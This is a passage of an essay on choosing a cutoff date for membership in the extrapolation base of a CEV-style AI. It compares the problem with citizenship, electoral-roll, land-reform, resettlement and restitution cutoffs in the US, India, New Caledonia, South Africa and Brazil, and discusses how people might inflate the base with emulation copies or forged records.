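Four moves in 97 years is about one every 24 years. If a cutoff announced in 2030 moved at that rate, and the moves came at random, the chance of at least one move before the AI is switched on in 2045 would be 1 − e^(−15/24), or about 46%. Not every move would admit copies, but if only one in a thousand did, a copy made in 2030 would still have about a 0.05% chance of counting. In the two-group example, copying would then be worthwhile at any price below about $46.

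That estimate is crude, and there are reasons to think it is too high. Congress designed registry to forgive old breaches of immigration law, so moving the date did not break a promise. Admitting a long-settled immigrant as a permanent resident also does not dilute citizens' votes, at least until the immigrant is naturalised, whereas each new member of the extrapolation base would reduce everyone else's share. The deadlock since 1986 suggests that a date can become very hard to move once it is politically contentious.

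There are also reasons to think the estimate is too low. Immigrants waiting for a new date couldn't vote for it, whereas most adults born after a 2004 cutoff will be voters in their own countries. Immigrants waiting for registry also had to live in the country for decades, often in fear of deportation. A compressed copy could wait 38 years on a disk at almost no cost, so even a very small chance that the date would move might be enough to motivate Dr. Evil.

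A cutoff that moves automatically would not solve the problem. If members had to exist for at least 15 years before switch-on, and everyone expected switch-on in 2045, the rule would amount to announcing a 2030 cutoff in advance.

### Proving where a family was in 1971

The cutoff in the Indian state of Assam shows that a government can keep a date fixed in law and still get the list of people wrong. Many people had crossed into Assam from what is now Bangladesh, and a movement against the migrants ended with the Assam Accord of 1985. The accord's cutoff is midnight on 24 March 1971, just before Bangladesh's war of independence from Pakistan. People who came later count as foreigners.

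India's Supreme Court later oversaw an update of the National Register of Citizens, first compiled in 1951, to establish who qualified. *Assam's National Register of Citizenship* (2018) explains that a person or an ancestor had to appear in the 1951 register, an electoral roll up to the cutoff, or another accepted document. Anyone relying on an ancestor also had to prove the relationship, for example with a birth certificate.

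About 33 million people submitted papers. A draft in July 2018 left out more than four million of them. OrissaPOST's *Over 19 lakh people excluded as final NRC is released* (2019) reports that the final register of 31 August 2019 included 31,121,004 people and excluded 1,906,657, about one applicant in 17. The facts about where families were in 1971 had not changed between the two lists, but the number left out fell by more than half because people had found better documents or officials had corrected their mistakes.

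Some of the results are hard to explain by date of arrival. Al Jazeera's *India excludes nearly 2 million people from Assam citizen list* describes Mijanur Rahman, a 47-year-old farmer. The list included him, his son and two of his daughters, but not his wife or his three youngest daughters, all under ten. If Rahman qualified by descent, so should all his daughters, unless the family lacked proof for the younger ones or officials doubted it. DW's *Future uncertain for Assam's 'rejected' citizens* reports that the register also left out members of indigenous communities, whose families had presumably lived in Assam long before the cutoff date.

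According to Global Voices' *Citizenship in limbo* (2026), many of the 1.9 million challenged their exclusion before special courts called Foreigners Tribunals, and the cases were still running in August 2026, seven years after the final list. This delay weakens one argument for a strict first roster, which is that later rounds can easily add people left out by mistake. An institution that puts the burden of proof on those it has left out may take years to hear their cases. An AI could presumably work much faster if it settled the doubtful cases before deciding anything else.

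The AI would also have an easier question to answer. Assam's officials had to establish where somebody's grandparents lived in 1971, while the AI would only have to establish whether a person existed at the cutoff date. Nobody needs a certificate to show that a woman of 60 was alive 20 years ago. If the AI could tell anyone's age to within a year by examining their body, then under a May 2004 cutoff only people born within a year of that date would need documents. About 250 million people now alive were born in that period, so the task would still be large, but most people would not have to prove anything.

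Those people's records might be missing or false. Some of the births that Australian hospitals recorded as 1 July 2004 may have happened a day or two earlier. Leigh told Martin that where parents had gained the bonus through falsified hospital records, it would have done no harm, meaning harm to the babies' health. If a birth date decided who had a say in the future, a midwife or registrar could sell false dates for a great deal of money.

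Emulations would raise Assam's harder question again, because examining a computer file doesn't reveal when the person it came from was born, or whether that person is already on the list in another form. The owner of an emulation made in 2035 would need evidence that the original person existed before the cutoff and evidence linking the file to that person. These correspond to the two kinds of document that Assam required.

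Assam also treats descent differently from the cutoffs that people have proposed for CEV. The child of a person who was there in 1971 qualifies regardless of when the child was born. A similar rule for the base would work much like automatically admitting children to a first roster. The rule would need to exclude copies from the definition of a descendant, because Dr. Evil would claim that his copies qualified.

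India did not apply the 1971 date equally to everyone. The Supreme Court upheld it in October 2024, but the national Citizenship Amendment Act of 2019 had already opened a path to citizenship for non-Muslims who had entered from Afghanistan, Bangladesh or Pakistan by the end of 2014. This in effect moved their cutoff by almost 44 years. Frontline reports that the Assam government told the police to treat these people differently from other suspected foreigners, and that the court's ruling put the instruction in legal doubt. Global Voices describes a two-track system that shields non-Muslims from the tribunals while Muslims still risk detention and deportation.

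A group with political power had thus moved the cutoff for the people it favoured. The guardians of a past cutoff for the extrapolation base would face the same temptation. They might never agree to admit everyone born later, but they might be persuaded to admit particular people, such as the young of one country or the emulations of one company's staff. Such exceptions could change the balance of the base more than a general extension would.

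### New Caledonia's frozen roll

The case closest to a permanent birth-date exclusion is in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Its indigenous people, the Kanak, are a minority there, and many of them want independence. They had reason to fear that immigration would dilute their vote. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended in a letter that large-scale immigration by French citizens be used to keep independence movements in check. This is probably the nearest recorded case to the inflation that CEV's critics imagine, because a government proposed adding people to a territory to change whose wishes would prevail. Migrants also resemble copies more than babies do, because they arrive as adults with opinions already formed, and many can arrive at once.

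The Nouméa Accord of 1998 created a New Caledonian citizenship and tied it to a restricted roll for elections to the provinces and the territory's Congress. A 2007 change to the French constitution froze this roll, using 8 November 1998 as the reference date. According to the local newspaper Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, the roll was open to residents who had arrived before 1998, their descendants and some people born in the territory. By 2024 it excluded nearly one voter in five.

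Some of these people had never lived anywhere else. For example, a woman born in the capital, Nouméa, in 2000, a year after her parents moved from France, has still never been able to vote for the assembly that governs her province as of 2026. A neighbour of the same age can vote because his parents arrived in the 1980s. According to a French Senate summary (Sénat, 2026), the freeze tends to exclude a growing part of the population. Any fixed birth date for the extrapolation base would do the same, and much faster, because it would exclude the neighbour too.

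In January 2024 the French government introduced a constitutional bill to correct what it saw as distortions caused by the freeze. The bill would have admitted anyone with at least ten years' residence to the electoral roll. Elections due by May 2024 were postponed to allow for the reform, according to a separate Sénat account. The bill's adoption in May set off riots, and the people most opposed to it were those whom the frozen date protected.

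France and the parties in New Caledonia reached an agreement at Bougival in July 2025 and a supplementary one in January 2026, but the process had failed by May. The French Senate (Sénat, 2026) reported that the prime minister then announced provincial elections for 28 June 2026 with an enlarged roll. A separate bill proposed adding the people born in New Caledonia to the roll, which the Senate's summary calls only a partial correction. Long-term residents born elsewhere would still have no vote unless they qualified under the existing rules.

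New Caledonia's Congress and the Senate both examined the bill on 18 May, and the National Assembly's law committee debated it the next day. In its report, the Assemblée nationale (2026) regretted the very tight schedule but urged members to pass the text unchanged, to preserve a compromise and to have it in force in time for the elections.

The date held for a long time because a constitutional amendment protected it better than an ordinary statute would have, and because the Kanak had strong reasons to defend it. After 26 years, the exclusion had become serious enough for Paris to try to change the rule, which led to riots and two years of postponed elections. The first change on which a compromise emerged was to admit people born in the territory. Their exclusion is the hardest to defend, since they didn't choose to come, and admitting them threatens the balance less than admitting every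 long-term resident would.

A similar compromise for the extrapolation base would admit people born after the cutoff but not copies. It might be easier to reach if the authorities provided for it when they set the date, before the two sides had spent decades defending their positions.

The comparison understates what the later-born would lose. People left off New Caledonia's provincial roll are still French citizens. They can vote for the president and the National Assembly, which can change the roll, and they can move to another part of France with full rights. Provincial elections are also normally held every five years. Someone left out of the extrapolation base could not move to a country that the AI's decisions didn't reach, and there might be no second extrapolation.

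## What land-reform and resettlement cutoffs show

Most families in the citizenship cases were trying to qualify one more person. Under some land laws, owners have had a reason to try something closer to Dr. Evil's scheme. When a government limits how much land each person may hold, an owner over the limit can keep it all by dividing it among more people.

### Nominal holders in India

From the 1950s onwards, Indian states passed land-ceiling laws, which limited how much land one person or family could hold. The state was to take any land above the ceiling, known as surplus land, and give it to people with little or none. Owners had plenty of warning. In January 1959 the governing Congress party called on every state to finish its ceiling law within the year. Uttar Pradesh (1960) published the reasons for its bill in the official gazette in August 1960, the year before it passed the Act.

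Many owners used the time to put land in other people's names, an arrangement known in India as *benami*, from words meaning "without a name". The nominal holder appears in the land register, while the real owner keeps control of the land and its income. BharatNotes' *Pre-Independence Land Systems*, a set of study notes and so a weak source, describes owners transferring land to relatives, servants or "fictitious persons" before the laws took effect. In the Lok Sabha (1976), the lower house of parliament, a member speaking on a ceiling bill for Delhi said that landlords in many states had escaped reform through benami transfers. LBSNAA's *Ceiling Laws in India*, from the academy that trains senior civil servants, lists benami and sham transfers among the reasons the programme achieved so little.

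Owners could also split their land legally. The same list includes laws that gave each adult son his own land ceiling and laws that treated every shareholder in a jointly owned family estate as a separate holder.

Suppose the ceiling is 20 acres and a landlord has 200. If he holds all of it in his own name, he loses 180 acres. Each nominal holder he registers land under protects another 20, so nine of them protect the whole estate.

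This is the closest historical parallel to inflating the extrapolation base. In both cases the rule allots something to each person, and someone who wants more adds people who will do as he wishes. The landlord needed only nine servants and cousins, and a tenth would have been no use to him. Dr. Evil would gain almost nothing from nine extra copies of himself in a base of ten billion, but he would have a reason to keep making them long after the first billion.

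CEV also has a protection that the ceiling laws lacked, because an AI would extrapolate what each person himself wanted. A nominal landholder went along with the real owner out of loyalty, fear or the hope of payment. If he tried to keep the land, Indian courts would generally enforce the owner's claim against him, until an Act of 1988 stopped them. Under CEV, the wishes of a nominal holder who resented the owner would count against the owner. An attacker would therefore gain little by bribing or threatening existing people. He would have to create minds that really agreed with him, for example by copying an emulation.

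Owners also got rid of people who could have claimed their land. Tenancy reforms in many states gave rights to whoever farmed a plot, but usually let the owner take back land to farm himself. Landlords evicted tenants before they could claim those rights, often recorded the evictions as voluntary surrenders, and then declared that they farmed the land themselves. The tenants lost their claims because they were no longer on the land when officials checked. If an AI's extrapolation base included only people alive when it was switched on, killing opponents beforehand would exclude them in the same way.

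Answers in parliament give the results of the ceiling laws up to 2009. The first figures in the table come from the Rajya Sabha (the upper house), in *Distribution of agricultural land* (1986), the second from the Lok Sabha's *Ceiling on Land Holdings* (2010), and the latest from a freedom-of-information response reported in Firstpost's *Land reform failure*.

| Date | Declared surplus (million acres) | Distributed (million acres) | Share distributed |
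|---|---|---|---|
| November 1986 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 58% |
| End of 2009 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 72% |
| December 2015 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 76% |

The land declared surplus by 1986 was only about 1% of India's cultivable land. By 2015 states had distributed 5.1 million acres to 5.78 million people, an average of 0.88 acres each, and LBSNAA describes the land's quality as "abysmally low". The total declared surplus has fallen since 1986, perhaps partly because owners won appeals.

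These totals don't show how much land the nominal holders hid, because LBSNAA also blames exemptions for plantations and religious bodies, slow courts and a lack of political will. But the ceilings clearly took far less land from large owners than supporters had hoped, and using nominal holders was one of the main ways owners avoided the limits.

### Cancelling transfers after the fact

In the early 1970s India's central government urged the states to lower their ceilings on landholdings and to make the new limits retroactive. Uttar Pradesh amended its law in 1973 so that officials would ignore transfers of surplus land made after 24 January 1971. If an owner had given 30 acres to a cousin in 1972, the state would calculate his surplus as though he still held the land. Maharashtra applied a similar rule to transfers made after 26 September 1970 in anticipation of the new law or to defeat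 it.

These dates caught people who had hurried to split their land while legislators were still debating, but they were much less effective against anyone who had responded to the first round of laws. An owner in Uttar Pradesh who divided his estate in 1959 did so more than eleven years before the retroactive date. The state also counted land that he still owned under someone else's name, but officials had to discover that it was his.

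Uttar Pradesh made an exception for transfers made in good faith, for an adequate price and without any hidden benefit to the seller. This is a test of motive, much like Gunnar Zarncke's proposal to ignore only those population changes that people make in order to influence CEV. Motive is easier to judge for a land sale than for a birth, which leaves no comparable evidence of why the parents wanted a child. An official can compare the sale price with what neighbouring fields sold for, and can ask whether the seller still collects the harvest.

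Retroactive dates also made old paperwork valuable. Under Indian law, a sale of land of any real value needs a registered deed, which records its registration date. But a Hindu family could divide its joint property by word of mouth, so an owner could say that he and his sons had agreed on a division in 1969, and no register would disprove it.

After a state identified surplus land, it still had to distribute it. Kerala's revised law had been in force since 1 January 1970. According to a minister's progress report to the Lok Sabha (1973), officials there had ordered owners to surrender 10,407 acres and had taken possession of 6,827, but had distributed only 1,192 acres, to 1,336 people.

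Ignoring a transfer of land does less harm than ignoring a person. When Uttar Pradesh cancelled the effect of a gift to a cousin, the cousin lost land he might never have controlled. An AI that ignored a copy of Dr. Evil who had been running for ten years would be disregarding someone with wishes of his own. Ignoring a stored copy that has never run would be much more like cancelling a deed.

### A census as the cutoff

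When a government plans a dam or a road and promises to compensate the people in its path, others may quickly move in, put up huts or plant trees to qualify. The World Bank's resettlement standard, which its *ESF Guidance Note 5* explains to borrowers, requires the borrower to set a cutoff date in conjunction with a census of the people affected. The borrower must publicise the date throughout the area in local languages, with a warning that the authorities may remove anyone who settles there later. If it has made the date clear and public, it owes nothing to people who move in afterwards.

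The Asian Development Bank has a similar rule. *Environmental and Social Standard 5* (Development Asia, 2023), a brochure on the bank's proposed standard, presented clearer requirements for declaring and disclosing the cutoff date as an improvement. Slides from Development Asia (2026) base the date on either the applicable law or the start of the census, and describe it as having "limited validity".

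Starting the census on the cutoff date leaves outsiders very little time to react. The enumerators also list people, buildings and crops, so a latecomer has to explain why he isn't on the list. The method is weakest before the count, when a clerk who knows the route of a planned road can tell his relatives, and the arrival of surveyors can suggest to others that a project is coming.

Setting the cutoff on the day it is announced would give the extrapolation base much the same protection. The authorities would have to prepare it quietly and complete the list quickly. They would also have to decide whether the date should ever expire, a question on which the two cases differ sharply.

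Suppose they set a cutoff in 2030 and promise a new one every five years until switch-on. Only children under five would ever be left out, which is much kinder to children than a permanent date. But suppose switch-on has the same chance of happening each year and is on average 15 years away. The chance that it comes after the next renewal is e^(−5/15), or about 72%. A copy made just after the first date would have that chance of counting, so in the example of two groups of 4 billion, copying would be profitable at any price below about $72,000.

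A bank can let its cutoff dates lapse because a squatter has to live on the site until the next census, and the authorities can remove him in the meantime. Dr. Evil, however, could keep his archive in storage until a cutoff lapsed.

Keeping an old cutoff date through a long project disadvantages people who were still minors on that date. The resettlement terms for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river in western India entitled displaced farming families to replacement land and gave adult sons their own entitlement. Gujarat counted a son as an adult only if he had turned 18 by 1 January 1987, but engineers raised the dam in stages and did not finish until 2017. A boy who was 17 on the cutoff date might be a married farmer with several children when the water reached his fields, and the state would still treat him as part of his father's household.

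The boy is better off than someone born after a cutoff for the extrapolation base, because he could at least share his father's land. His case also suggests why people who accept a cutoff date at first may come to resent it. The rule separated men from children in 1987, but ten years later it separated men of 28 from men of 27.

### South Africa's choice of 1913

Colonists had been taking land in South Africa since the seventeenth century, so the country's first democratic government had to decide how far back restitution should go. Under section 25(7) of the 1996 Constitution, people and communities who lost property after 19 June 1913 because of racially discriminatory laws or practices are entitled to its return or to other fair redress, to the extent that an Act of Parliament provides.

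The Natives Land Act, which took effect on 19 June 1913, barred Black South Africans from buying or renting land from other groups outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. It was the first such law for the whole country, and later removals built on it, so the date's meaning was obvious to everyone involved.

The government also had practical reasons for the cutoff. Its 1997 White Paper on land policy warned that older claims would rest largely on membership of a chiefdom or kingdom, that the claims would overlap, and that the descendants of each group now numbered in the millions. The government feared that weighing such claims would revive ethnic politics. Arbital gives similar reasons for keeping the boundary of the extrapolation base simple.

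The simple boundary leaves out most of the colonial conquest. The Khoi and San peoples lost much of their land in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and Xhosa communities lost theirs in frontier wars that ended in 1879. In 2013 the government said it would explore exceptions for descendants of the Khoi and San, but the constitutional date remained. A later date for the extrapolation base raises similar complaints, and so would an earlier one, as the commenter who asked "why not 1900?" pointed out.

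People excluded by a cutoff date may also argue that they meet it as it stands. The Richtersveld community, in the far north-west of South Africa, had lived on land that Britain annexed in 1847. The state claimed that they had lost ownership then, 66 years before the cutoff. In 2003 the Constitutional Court held that their ownership under indigenous law had survived the annexation, and that they had lost the land after the 1913 cutoff, when the state took control of it following the discovery of diamonds.

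An emulation could raise the same kind of argument. A copy made in 2035 from a 2029 brain scan might say that he had existed since the scan and so met a 2030 cutoff. The rule would need to specify in advance whether an emulation begins when the brain is scanned, when the copy is made or when it is first run.

South Africa also set a deadline for making a claim, 31 December 1998. A family that lost its farm in 1960 could therefore meet the first date and miss the second. Claimants lodged about 80,000 claims in time. Parliament reopened the process in 2014 for five more years, and people lodged over 160,000 new claims. The Constitutional Court struck down the reopening in July 2016 because Parliament had not properly consulted the public. The court kept the new claims on file but stopped officials from processing them while thousands of older ones were still waiting. It gave Parliament two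 years to pass a valid law, but Parliament did not do so in time.

Some of the new claimants may have applied opportunistically, but many had probably never heard of the first deadline or could not find their papers in time. A cutoff for the extrapolation base should not need a second date of this kind, since the AI could look for members rather than wait for them to apply. The exceptions would be people whose membership depended on evidence that only their families held, such as frozen patients or, if the rule included them, the dead. For those groups, a short registration period would favour well-informed families.

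### Brazil's dispute over 5 October 1988

Brazil has argued for years about whether Indigenous land claims should have a cutoff date. Under a criterion called the *marco temporal*, or time limit, Indigenous peoples could claim only land that they held or were disputing in court on 5 October 1988 (Correio Braziliense, *Gilmar vota para manter íntegra de decisão sobre marco temporal*, 2026). Brazil's present Constitution came into force that day.

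The main supporters of the 1988 cutoff are the farming bloc in Congress. They rely on Article 231 of the Constitution, which protects lands that Indigenous peoples traditionally occupy, and they read the present tense as referring to the day the Constitution took effect. Their best argument is that the cutoff gives landowners certainty. A farmer who bought his land with a state title in 1995 could check whether anyone was claiming it in 1988, but he can't easily check whether a community had ties to it in 1930.

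Under the criterion, communities that settlers had already driven out have no claim unless they had gone to court. This rewards whoever completed an expulsion before the date, as Jiro noticed when he asked why a population reduced by mass murder should be more acceptable than one enlarged by uploading. In la diaria's *¿Quién paga el precio de la gobernabilidad en Brasil?* (2026), Fernando Baggio, an official at Funai, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, asks why the date should not be 22 April 1500, when the Portuguese arrived. A 1500 cutoff would make all of Brazil Indigenous land. He argues that the same Article 231 covers people who were absent in 1988 because others had expelled them, provided they can prove a traditional link to the territory.

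The Supreme Court and Congress have repeatedly overruled each other on the question.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The Supreme Court rejected the 1988 criterion, and Congress passed a law restoring it days later |
| December 2023 | Congress overrode President Lula's veto, with the votes of 321 deputies and 53 senators |
| December 2025 | The Senate approved a constitutional amendment containing the criterion, and the Supreme Court struck it out of the 2023 law |
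| June 2026 | The court began to hear appeals, and its president, Edson Fachin, suspended them by asking for more time |
| August 2026 | The court resumed the appeals on the 7th, and another request suspended them on the 14th |

Jovem Pan's *Fachin suspende julgamento de recursos contra decisão sobre Marco Temporal* (2026) and Brasil de Fato's *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal* (2026) report the two suspensions. A judge's request for more time may now last up to 90 days, according to Estado de Minas' *‘Botão de pânico’* (2026), so the August request could run into November. An earlier request halted the case for almost two years. The amendment was before the Chamber of Deputies on 2 October 2026, according to Ventura Fernández's *Por que e como a PEC 48/2023, que institui o marco temporal* (2026). If the Chamber also passes it, the Constitution will include the criterion,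 which the court has been rejecting on constitutional grounds.

For now, the 1988 date does not decide who may claim land. The court's 2023 ruling based a community's claim on its ties to the place but, according to Jovem Pan, still used the date to help determine how much the state owed the present occupiers. If Indigenous people were already contesting the land before the Constitution took effect, the occupiers could be compensated only for buildings, crops and other improvements made in good faith. Otherwise, the court treated the occupiers as having settled in good faith, and they could also be paid for the bare land.

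The extrapolation base could use a date in the same limited way. People who existed before the cutoff would be members automatically. Anyone who came into existence later could join once the AI was satisfied that they were not a copy of an existing person. A child born after the cutoff would be delayed only by the time this check took. The rule would work only as well as the AI's test for telling a child from a copy.

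Brazil has been slow to check Indigenous land claims. The 1988 Constitution gave the federal government five years to mark out all Indigenous lands. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *STF volta a julgar recursos sobre Lei do Marco Temporal nesta sexta* (2026), the Supreme Court found in December 2025 that the state had failed to do so and gave it ten more years. La diaria reports that 73 territories the government has declared Indigenous are still waiting for the process to finish.

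The Rio dos Índios territory waited 17 years between its declaration in 2006 and Lula's confirmation of its boundaries in 2023. In April 2026 its Kaingang residents were still demanding that the state compensate the other occupiers and finish removing them. Under the December 2025 ruling, occupiers may stay until the government has paid them, so delay favours whoever is already on the land. In the extrapolation base, delay would favour the people already on the list, who would be making decisions while others waited.

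### Forged papers and forged minds

Any cutoff date in the past makes earlier evidence valuable, which gives people a reason to forge it. Brazilians call the seizure of land with false titles *grilagem*, from *grilo*, a cricket. Forgers are said to have shut new documents in a drawer with live crickets, which stained and gnawed the paper until it looked old. False claims are still a practical risk. Jovem Pan reports that Justice Cristiano Zanin objected to the 2025 ruling partly because it accepts a simple document showing a state grant as sufficient grounds for compensating an owner for bare land. He wanted rigorous proof, so that the payments would not reward illegitimate occupation.

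Some features of land help expose false claims to it. The total area is fixed, so a surveyor can add up the holdings in a village and compare the sum with the village's area. If two people hold titles to the same field, at least one title is wrong. A false claim also harms a particular person, perhaps a neighbour or an evicted tenant, who knows the field's history and has a strong reason to object.

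The extrapolation base has no fixed size, and each false member slightly reduces everyone's share. Adding a million false members to the 5.4 billion people who would be in the base today under a May 2004 cutoff would reduce each genuine member's share by about 0.02%, a loss nobody would notice or have much reason to investigate. However, while a landlord could register fields to a person who didn't exist, that wouldn't work with an AI that extrapolates living people, because it would find no mind to extrapolate.

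Registering invented people could work if the dead kept their places in the extrapolation base, since many of them left few records. A corrupt registrar could invent a farmer who was born in 1950 and died in 2006, and forge letters describing his opinions. The AI would have no body or brain to examine, but the same would be true of most real farmers who died that year. Counting the dead would weaken the motive for killing members, but it would also make it possible again to register nominal holders, whose opinions would be written by the people who invented them.

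Someone could edit an emulation made in 2040 to remember a childhood in the 1990s, since its memories are data in a computer file. He might sincerely believe those memories, so asking him about his past would prove nothing, and the AI would have to rely on outside records.

A cutoff on the day of the announcement or in the near future would make evidence of membership easier to protect. Each government could run its whole population register through a hash function and publish the resulting code on the cutoff date. Adding a name later would change the code. This would not work for a past date such as 2004, because nobody published codes for the registers of that time. The code also would not reveal errors or invented names already in the register, so governments would need to let one another inspect the lists beforehand. Announcing the inspection too early would give forgers time to add names.
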